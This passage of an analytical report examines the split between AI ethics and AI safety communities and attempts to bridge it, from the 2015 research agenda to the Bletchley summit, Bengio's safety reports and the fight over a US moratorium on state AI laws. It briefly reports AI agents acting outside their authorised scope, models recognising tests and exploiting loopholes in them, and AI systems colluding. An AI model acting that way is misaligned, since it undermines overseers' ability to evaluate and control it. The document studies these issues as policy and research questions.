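- *Certainty*: is the problem well understood or speculative?
- *Extremity*: does the researcher care about effects of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

Each answer can fall anywhere on a scale. Capabilities and impacts are both about time, in different senses, while certainty and extremity help explain why people choose the problems they do. Researchers who want to prevent the worst outcomes usually have to accept some speculation, because the harms with solid evidence behind them tend to be smaller. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this tension was perhaps a central cause of the divide.

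The labels can also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that such AI was no threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superhuman AI was close. Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and whether it could achieve anything yet, which a survey of arrival dates could not settle.

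The next table applies the four questions to three cases. Some of the entries are open to dispute, especially those on unemployment.

| Question | Biased hiring software | An AI agent acting outside its authorised scope | Mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing AI, some of it quite simple | Existing AI, though stronger agents could do more harm | Probably more advanced AI than exists now |
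| Impacts | Immediate, with possible effects on a whole career | Immediate, and permanent in the worst case | Spread over years or decades |
| Certainty | Fairly high, because auditors can compare rejection rates | High that it happens, low on how bad it could get | Low, because new jobs may replace the old ones |
| Extremity | Serious for the people rejected | Anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe | Very large, but well short of extinction |
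| Place in the 2015 agenda | None | Long-term half | Near-term half |

By 2026 it would make at least as much sense to call loss of control a near-term concern and unemployment a long-term one, because loss of control now appears in AI companies' own incident reports, while mass unemployment is still a forecast.

Biased hiring software, which seems a clear near-term concern, could have lasting effects. If a program turns away qualified women for ten years, they gain less experience, and the next program learns from records in which women look less qualified. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting this combination of existing AI and long-term effects because neither label covers it. They placed most of their own work in this category. They placed AI Now's research, which also concerns existing AI, at the immediate end of the impacts scale.

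None of the four questions is about who suffers from a system or who profits from it, which Crawford and Gebru cared about most. Prunkl and Whittlestone recognised that some people prioritise the worst off, but treated this as a further reason for choosing a problem. Two researchers could therefore agree on every entry in a column of the table and still disagree about, for example, whether to correct the hiring program or ban it.

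### A catastrophe that builds up slowly

Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries about existential risk differed from Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and people usually imagine it as a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that AI could also cause such a catastrophe gradually, through the sort of harm Gebru studies.

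A *decisive* catastrophe, in Kasirzadeh's terms, is abrupt and enormous, and typically happens because a superintelligent system pursues a goal and nobody can stop it. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions, none of which needs to be dangerous to humanity on its own, weaken society over the years until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

As a toy example, suppose a society has 100 points of resilience and a large blackout would remove 40. It would survive with 60. If five separate AI problems had first worn away 15 points each, only 25 would be left, and the same blackout would bring the society down. Any one of those problems alone would have left 85 points, enough to survive the blackout. The society would also survive if people repaired the damage from each problem before the next one arrived. The hypothesis therefore depends on damage building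 up faster than people can repair it. Kasirzadeh allowed for temporary recoveries but assumed that society would become more fragile overall.

Her own illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and states watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust keeps governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Unemployment causes some of the gradual damage in this scenario, and an agent acting outside its authorised scope could plausibly launch the attack that triggers the crisis.

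Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but most of those economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

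She also considered whether so many small effects would be impossible to track. She answered that the complexity is real and that monitors should look for early warning signs, but she left it to later work to identify those signs and test the hypothesis in simulations. For now, the 2040 story shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable but gives little idea of how likely it is.

The distinction suggests that a government could divide the work of regulation between two systems. Kasirzadeh thought decisive risks called for central control of advanced AI, much like the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wanted a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

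But accumulative risk is a limited basis for joining the two sets of concerns. It gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about present harms only if those harms weaken society as a whole, and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that not every social risk does. A woman rejected by a biased program has been wronged even if society is perfectly resilient. FLI's 2015 competition had a similar effect because it prioritized near-term research that could be a first step towards long-term solutions. In both cases, someone who studies discrimination has to show that it leads to something else.

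### Appeals to common ground

Baum wanted to unite the two groups around what they already shared. His 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* urged them to work together on near-term and long-term threats, and he developed the idea in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called the factions *presentists* and *futurists*, and argued that they had more in common than either noticed. Many futurists prioritize the distant future because they think all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. Baum found it ironic that the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias, an issue futurists tend to overlook.

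Baum proposed a different division, between *societalists*, who want researchers to develop AI for its effects on society, and *intellectualists*, who want them to develop it for its own sake. Both presentists and futurists could be societalists. To illustrate the change, Baum rewrote Crawford's complaint that fear of superintelligence was a distraction from present harms. In his version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", and the neglected problems include both discrimination and a possible threat to humanity.

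Baum advised emphasising near-term AI because researchers and politicians were already interested in it. He expected researchers who came to care about the social effects of their work to keep caring, and so to deal with today's long-term problems once those became current. Some would also think harder about ethics and begin to care about future generations. Lawyers who learned how AI works in order to regulate self-driving cars would be better prepared for more powerful systems. For technical work, he pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei had said in an interview that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, and that people from both factions had praised the paper.

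One weakness is that hardly anybody would admit to being an intellectualist. Kasirzadeh noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both say they are developing advanced AI to benefit humanity. A coalition of everyone who wants AI to benefit society would therefore include the companies that Gebru and Torres accused of hiding behind such language. Baum's policy suggestions have the same problem. He thought a general rule, such as choosing whichever design is more beneficial to society, could stay relevant as AI changed, but an employer and a rejected applicant would probably disagree about which hiring program is more beneficial.

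Baum also looked for opportunities that "require no compromise or other sacrifice". Such opportunities are worth taking, but the distraction argument is about cases where one group gains and the other loses. A presentist could also be a little suspicious of the advice to emphasise near-term AI, since part of its purpose is to turn some presentists into futurists. Baum did not hide this, and he expected both groups to gain.

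Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) made the narrower claim in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that people worried about the long term should pay attention to the short term, because research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could greatly affect what happens later. People worried about the short term could learn from the other group's forecasting and its plans for unlikely events.

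Unlike Baum's approach, the one in the joint article does not need everyone to share a purpose. A lawyer working on liability for self-driving cars might learn from a forecaster that the rules should also cover systems that act without a driver, an owner or a fixed location. The forecaster might learn from the lawyer that courts take years to settle such questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2015 that near-term work could help with long-term concerns, and the joint article adds that long-term work could also help with near-term ones.

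The exchange is uneven, however. People concerned with the long term could gain a great deal, because near-term work may help to determine the long-term outcome. Researchers on present harms get advice about the future in return, and many of them doubted the forecasts to begin with. Two problems can also be connected without work on one being a good way to solve the other. Rules on hiring software are connected to the control of superintelligence through courts and regulators, but someone who cared only about superintelligence would rarely start with hiring.

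### Agreeing without a shared theory

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested that the two groups could cooperate without resolving their disagreement. They borrowed the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law, where people support the same measure for different reasons and leave those reasons out of the agreement. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies adopted.

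They thought an agreement of this kind made sense under two conditions. The theoretical disagreement has to be relatively intractable, meaning that nobody is likely to settle it soon or there is too little time to try. There must also be an urgent, shared practical problem.

Whether AI researchers should publish work that others could misuse was among their examples. An agreement on it might develop like this:

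1. Both groups recognise the practical question. Researchers are about to publish a method, and once it is out nobody can take it back.
2. They check whether they need to settle their theoretical dispute first. They cannot soon agree on how dangerous advanced AI will be, and the publication will not wait.
3. They look for a measure that each can support, such as a review of possible misuse before publication. One group wants it because criminals might use the method against vulnerable people. The other wants researchers to get used to caution before much more dangerous systems exist.
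4. They state the measure precisely, without saying which reason is correct.
5. They return to the theoretical dispute later, when the measure is in place.

Stix and Maas saw similar opportunities in military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets the authorities monitor people or shape what they believe. Someone worried about the present might oppose such technology because it invades privacy, while someone worried about the distant future might fear that a government could use a more advanced version to impose its values permanently. Both could support a law requiring anyone who uses the technology to disclose that they do.

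They also argued from history that a united group has more influence. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, which improved public discussion of the subject. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. By contrast, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left people with an oversimplified picture of their field.

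Three selected cases cannot show that unity usually works, and the two successes resemble the AI case less than they seem to. The biologists at Asilomar mostly belonged to one profession, and the opponents of missile defence already agreed on what they wanted to stop. Neither group had to unite people who regarded one another's central concern as a distraction.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out which future questions it covers. It is a stopgap, and reaching one too early may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. They also warned against agreeing only on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly. People would then stop arguing about their differences without gaining any actual policy, which Stix and Maas called a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario".

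### Was the 2015 letter such an agreement?

In some ways the 2015 letter fits the description well. Its signatories disagreed about superintelligence, but the letter did not mention it, and each could support more research for a different reason. The dispute was also intractable, because neither side could have shown in January 2015 when superintelligent machines would arrive or how they would behave.

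The condition of urgency is harder to meet. Some of the near-term problems were pressing, but the insurance argument for the long-term research only gave a reason to start early. It did not describe an emergency, and nobody had a decision to make that month.

The letter departs most from what Stix and Maas recommended by being vague. Its signatories agreed only on a broad aim, not on which projects to support or how to divide money among them. That is close to the sort of principle Stix and Maas warned about. But the letter did lead to action, because FLI turned the aim into a competition within days. FLI had Musk's money and didn't need to ask the signatories how to spend it.

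The agreement did not state what the research was ultimately for. Reviewers in the competition had to rank proposals, so somebody had to decide, and FLI did so in its priority rule. A signatory who doubted superintelligence might have been surprised by the rule but had no grounds for complaint, since nothing in the letter ruled it out.

### One budget, two purposes

Incompletely theorized agreements work best for measures that both groups can have in full. For example, one group might want a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents because it would expose discrimination, and the other because it would give early warning of systems that escape control. If the law passes, each group gets what it wanted without leaving less for the other.

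Suppose the regulator has 20 inspectors. They can investigate hiring software or test powerful agents, but an hour spent on one is not available for the other. One group would assign 18 inspectors to hiring software, and the other would assign 18 to agents. To choose between them, the regulator has to answer two questions that the agreement left out: how likely a catastrophe is, and how to weigh it against harm that people are already suffering.

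The government could split the inspectors ten and ten. That may be a good compromise, but both groups think it is wrong, and it will last only as long as their relative strength stays the same. If the government cuts the inspectors to eight, the argument will start again, and the text of the law won't help to settle it.

Attention from politicians and the public causes the same difficulty. Stix and Maas thought the two groups would damage each other if they treated it as zero-sum. That is good advice when a single bill can serve both groups, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill in a session has to choose if they want different ones.

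The agreements that Stix and Maas proposed can remove many unnecessary quarrels around the divide, but they can't settle how a foundation should divide its grants. This is a serious limitation, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh described the divide itself as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding. Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 project on dividing safety funding between different time horizons was at least aimed at the right question, but it would have had to make assumptions about the risks.

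### The case for staying apart

It may also be better not to join the fields. Even Stix and Maas did not want the communities to merge, and they thought diversity was generally good for science.

The main reason to keep the fields separate is that they are then less likely to overlook the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two fields had a 20 percent chance of overlooking a serious problem. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook it only 4 percent of the time, while a merged field in which everyone had learned the same assumptions might overlook it 20 percent of the time. Two fields that study the same technology are never fully independent, but something similar happened in 2015, when the joint agenda had no heading for discrimination and a separate group of researchers was already working on it.

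Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour working together on some problems, describe several advantages of the alternatives. Separate communities can pursue their own questions without weakening them to fit a joint programme. Open confrontation can show whose evidence people accept or ignore, and how money influences what counts as serious research. A researcher who stays out of the dispute can get on with technical work and may protect its funding if one side becomes politically unpopular.

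Joining the two sets of concerns can also make people appear to agree when they don't. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warned that people may mention the other community's concerns as cover while leaving their own methods unchanged. A company could add a paragraph on fairness to a report about catastrophic risk and call the result responsible AI. Critics who worked in the same institute, or depended on the same grant, might find it harder to object.

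Keeping the fields separate also has drawbacks. Each may reinvent methods that the other already has, and a safeguard that solves one field's problem may create one for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cited a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models against marginalised groups. They also cited a mathematical result that it is harder to make a learning system both robust and private than to make it either one alone. A researcher who measures only toxicity or only robustness would not notice the resulting bias or loss of privacy.

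For this reason Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguished between joining communities, joining world views and joining problems, and argued only for the last. They recommended that researchers from both fields study how safeguards interfere with one another. They also suggested that the two fields work out together what tests of AI systems can establish, since researchers in both complain that popular tests do not measure what they are meant to. They found that only six of the 163 papers that did not ignore the other field were about what happens when many AI systems interact. Systems that are each safe alone may collude, or may all fail at once because they share a component.

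One weakness of this evidence is that a language model identified the themes in those 163 papers, and the researchers did not check its work against independent judgments. But the examples of conflicting safeguards come from the cited papers, so they do not depend on the model's sorting.

Working on shared problems avoids many of the drawbacks of merging, because each group keeps its own methods and journals and can still criticise the other. But it leaves open how much money should go to research on hiring software and how much to research on runaway agents.

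### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The most visible recent attempt to bring the communities themselves together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit whose president, Stuart Russell, helped write the 2015 agenda. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* gives its founding year as 2024. The association partly revives the idea of that agenda, this time with both fields in the name.

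IASEAI held its first conference on February 6 and 7, 2025, at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Governments met in the city soon afterwards for the AI Action Summit. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, attendance was free but by invitation only, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster. ICT4Peace, which took part, reported that the participants came from universities, industry, government and civil society.

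The second conference ran from February 24 to 26, 2026, at UNESCO's headquarters, also in Paris. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended.

The programme covered subjects from both fields. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on AI, human values and social norms, where Nathan Walker presented an index of AI and human rights and Marc Rotenberg spoke about trends in AI governance. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) presented work on safe AI and helped run a workshop on collaboration between disciplines. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that the meeting stressed the need for international "red lines" that AI developers must not cross.

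Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard IASEAI as an effort to build a community with knowledge of both fields. Two conferences are not much to judge it by, and most accounts come from participants or admirers. The attendance figures are evidence that many researchers will go to a meeting with both "safe" and "ethical" in its name, but not that a specialist in human rights and a specialist in runaway agents changed anything about each other's work. The joint conference on AI, Ethics, and Society has brought together a similar mix of people since 2018, yet the gap in co-authorship remained wide in the following years.

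A better test would be to spend a few years comparing the people who spoke in Paris with applicants whom IASEAI turned away. If the speakers wrote more papers with members of the other field, the meetings probably helped. Agreement on red lines would also be good evidence, if the participants could say exactly what they wanted to prohibit.

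## Have joint agendas worked in policy and campaigning since late 2023?

Governments and campaigners have also tried joint agendas. Their results are easier to check than a conference's, because it is clear whether an official body's remit includes a subject and whether a bill has passed.

### The Bletchley summit

The UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing physical, psychological or economic harm from AI. But officials mostly limited the summit to misuse, such as AI that helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and national policies, but said they did not mean to minimise these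 issues.

A few months later, Nelson complained that the British government was narrowing the meaning of "safety". In this guide, at least, officials kept the definition broad but narrowed the agenda.

More than 100 organisations and individuals objected to the AI summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that the signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the main trade union federations of Britain and the United States. They called the summit a closed-door event about remote risks, dominated by the companies that built the AI systems. The harms they cited instead were an algorithm firing a worker and a lender unfairly profiling a borrower because of a postcode.

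The unions and rights groups also argued that dealing with near-term problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Ó hÉigeartaigh had made the same argument in 2015, but the groups used it to say that near-term problems should come first.

The word "frontier" caused a separate dispute. AI companies used it for models more capable than any that existed. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that such a term excluded existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The government's definition partly met his objection, because it included models that matched the best ones available. But it still excluded a simple hiring program, even one that wrongly rejected many people. In *AI Safety Summit*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Marsh thought the UK could have chosen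 another approach and did not need to focus entirely on frontier risks.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, jointly called fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of dealing with them. But the agenda at the end of the declaration is entirely about frontier risks. The governments undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and develop domestic policies to address them, while mostly welcoming other bodies' work on bias and privacy.

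Discussions at the 2023 AI Safety Summit were broader than the agenda. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists AI's spread through society as one of four main themes, alongside misuse, unexpected capabilities and "rogue AI". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that the roughly 150 participants disagreed about which risks should have priority. Many wanted governments to tackle existing harms with the same energy and urgency as those at the frontier.

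However, the practical results mostly concerned frontier AI. Several governments and companies agreed that states would help test new models before release. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science of frontier AI, and it launched an AI Safety Institute. The objectors did win a promise that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

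### What happened to bias in Bengio's report

Bengio's group began with a broad scope. Its *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, described biased outputs as a harm already happening and mass unemployment and loss of control as possible later ones. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio and 95 other experts, has separate sections on all three and also covers privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of AI research in a few countries. Apart from its limit to general-purpose AI, it was about as broad as the 2015 agenda, and it included discrimination, the largest omission from that agenda.

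A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, this leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

| Subject | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | About 8 pages. Evidence had grown and included subtler forms; remedies were improving but could conflict with accuracy and privacy | No section |
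| Labour | About 9 pages. Many people could lose their jobs, though many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses | About 5 pages. No effect yet on overall employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations |
| Loss of control | About 10 pages. Beyond existing systems; experts disagreed widely about the next several years | About 8 pages. Still beyond existing systems, but models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them |

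The page counts understate the shift because the whole report became shorter. Loss of control rose from about 10 percent of the chapter on risks to about 15 percent, while labour stayed at a little over 9 percent and bias fell from about 8 percent to zero. The conclusion about loss of control is also out of date, because the evidence came from before December 2025 and AI companies have since reported incidents of their own.

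Bengio wrote in his foreword that the change followed extensive consultation. He thought rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and he wanted to complement other work, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. These are sensible reasons for specialising, but they don't fully explain which subjects stayed. Bengio and colleagues kept scams and fake intimate images, even though they called the existence of these harms well documented. Bias was less settled, since a year earlier the experts had reported new forms of it and said that no combination of techniques fully resolved it.

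The report's contributors were still a mixed group. One of the two lead writers was Carina Prunkl, who had argued alongside Whittlestone that "near-term" and "long-term" were poor labels. Kasirzadeh and Stix were in the writing group, Nelson and Russell were senior advisers, and Dobbe, who had criticised the 2025 edition for its technical framing, was an informal reviewer. So several of the people who had tried hardest to connect the two sets of concerns helped to produce the narrower edition.

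The narrower scope also did not bring wider official support. The United States nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2025 edition but is not on the list of countries that did so for 2026.

### From safety to security

The promise about the AI Safety Institute lasted 15 months. On February 14, 2025, at a security conference in Munich, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

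In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the remit the previous government had announced at Bletchley, and The Independent also reported that the institute's existing remit covered AI's wider effects on society. If Kyle was right, the institute had never done much about bias and the 2023 promise had meant little; otherwise, he had just withdrawn that promise.

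In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through work on checking AI products. Britain's official work on discrimination therefore continued, but outside its best-known AI research body.

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" and accused the department of downgrading its ethical standards, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

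The long-term half of the old remit remained. In his letter, Kyle cited Bengio's first full report and warned that dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the government must not ignore this.

The institute still had a joint agenda after it was renamed in February 2025, since fraud and AI-made images of child abuse are as near-term as biased hiring. It had replaced one set of present harms with another that was easier to describe as crime, rather than dropping near-term concerns in favour of long-term ones. A police force and a safety researcher can both work under the heading of security, but someone who studies whether a benefits office treats disabled claimants fairly would struggle to find a place there.

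### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, Republicans on a US House committee added a provision to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This threatened efforts to address both near-term and long-term concerns, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and most new rules came from the states. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two of Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

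Within days, on May 19, the campaign group Demand Progress sent House leaders a letter of opposition from more than 140 organisations. The group's *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* names the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents staff at Google's parent company, among the signatories. A sentence quoted by the privacy group EPIC (2025) combines the two sets of concerns, stating that without federal law, millions of Americans remained more vulnerable to threats "such as discrimination" and everyone was exposed to "unpredictable safety risks".

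Two days later Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and technology, announced another letter, from 77 groups. It had led the effort with Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, a youth organisation that had co-sponsored a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. In this case at least, a group concerned with catastrophe shared the lead with groups concerned with children.

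Civil rights organisations mostly sent their own letter. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported that more than 50 of them, including the NAACP and Color of Change, had written to senators in June. The various groups wanted the same vote, and some signed the same letters, but they did not form one organisation or agree on one argument. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee promoted this variety on a web page titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The title could also describe an incompletely theorized agreement, in which parties support the same decision for different reasons.

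State officials from both parties also opposed the proposed ban on state AI regulation. According to the press release *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 130 Republican state legislators, 129 Democratic legislators and one independent signed another letter. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Seventeen Republican governors also asked Congress to drop the ban, according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

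### The compromise that failed

The coalition nearly lost when, shortly before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor in the Senate. According to the Star, the ban would last five years, and states could still protect children online and artists' voices, as long as their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

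This threatened the coalition because it offered some members what they wanted and left out the rest. Suppose five causes (children, artists, workers, civil rights and catastrophic risk) each have the support of 12 different senators, for a total of 60 of the 100 votes. If an exemption satisfies the senators who care about children and artists, the other three causes have only 36 votes and lose. Real senators care about more than one cause, but the arithmetic explains why the moratorium's supporters would offer exemptions, and why they would exempt the most popular causes.

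Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed striking the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of July 1. According to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, the moratorium had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, who opposed Trump's wider bill, cast the only vote against. Many of the 99 probably joined once they knew which side would win, so the total doesn't show how many senators the coalition had persuaded.

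The coalition's breadth may still have helped. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), thought the proposal had failed partly because it endangered so many laws at once, from children's safety to artists' rights. ARI had helped to organise the opposition, so he had reason to credit the coalition. The main rival explanation is that governors, attorneys general and state legislators were defending their own powers and might have defeated the moratorium without help from AI campaigners. The exemptions failed when one senator changed her mind, and the public letters can't show which of these pressures moved her.

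That November, Republicans considered attaching a similar ban to a defence bill. More than 250 organisations objected, including unions, parents' groups, artists and environmentalists, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the ban, but in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Later a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, introduced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Demand Progress attacked as a new federal ban on state regulation. According to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, more than 130 organisations opposed it. That was about half as many as in November, but they still included the large union SEIU and the Young People's Alliance.

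### One demand, many reasons

All these letters asked Congress for one thing, although their signatories had many reasons. The Future of Life Institute took much the same approach in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support.

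Unlike the institute's pause letter of March 2023, the new text had a single demand. But its short introduction listed reasons ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction, so a trade unionist and someone who feared extinction could each find a reason to sign. Discrimination was still not among the reasons listed.

More than 100,000 people signed, several times as many as signed the pause letter. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as expected, but also Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Bannon and Rice agree on little else, and a longer list of policies would probably have lost one of them. The narrow demand therefore attracted a politically wider group than the 2015 letter, whose best-known supporters were scientists and technology executives.

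The petition for a ban has had little practical effect despite its long list of signatories. No government has imposed the ban, and companies have gone on building more capable systems. The far more modest Bletchley Declaration led to an institute and a series of reports, although its signatories were governments that could act on their own promises. The opponents of the moratorium had ordinary lobbying power, but they also had a bill to defeat and a date by which senators had to vote. The petition has no such bill or date. If senators one day vote on a ban, the list of signatories could become much more useful.

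### From a vote to a research field

The campaign against the moratorium worked even though its members didn't have to agree on priorities. A civil rights group could protect a state law on biased hiring while Encode protected one on catastrophic risk, and keeping one law did not require giving up the other.

Opposing a law is also easier than writing one. The organisations wanted to keep the states free to act, which let them put off deciding what the states should do. After the vote, Cantwell spoke of working together on a federal framework, which would have required the same groups to agree on definitions, duties and exemptions. The European Union settled these in its AI Act, but only with years of negotiation and a large official staff.

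The groups that wrote to Congress never had to review each other's work, but researchers who share a field do, so they can't postpone these choices in the same way. Every year, someone has to decide which proposals to fund, whom to hire and what counts as good evidence. Unlike a coalition, which can dissolve after a vote, a field also has to train students and keep them employed.

The two cases closest to research are the British institute and Bengio's report. Both started with a broad remit and later dropped bias while keeping loss of control. This fits the idea that joint agendas are harder to maintain when people must divide limited resources, in these cases the institute's staff and the report's pages. Politics could also explain the change, since by 2025 bias had become an unpopular subject with the US administration, and ministers in London had their own reasons for preferring security.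 The two cases are also not independent, because the renamed institute supplied much of the secretariat for the 2026 report.
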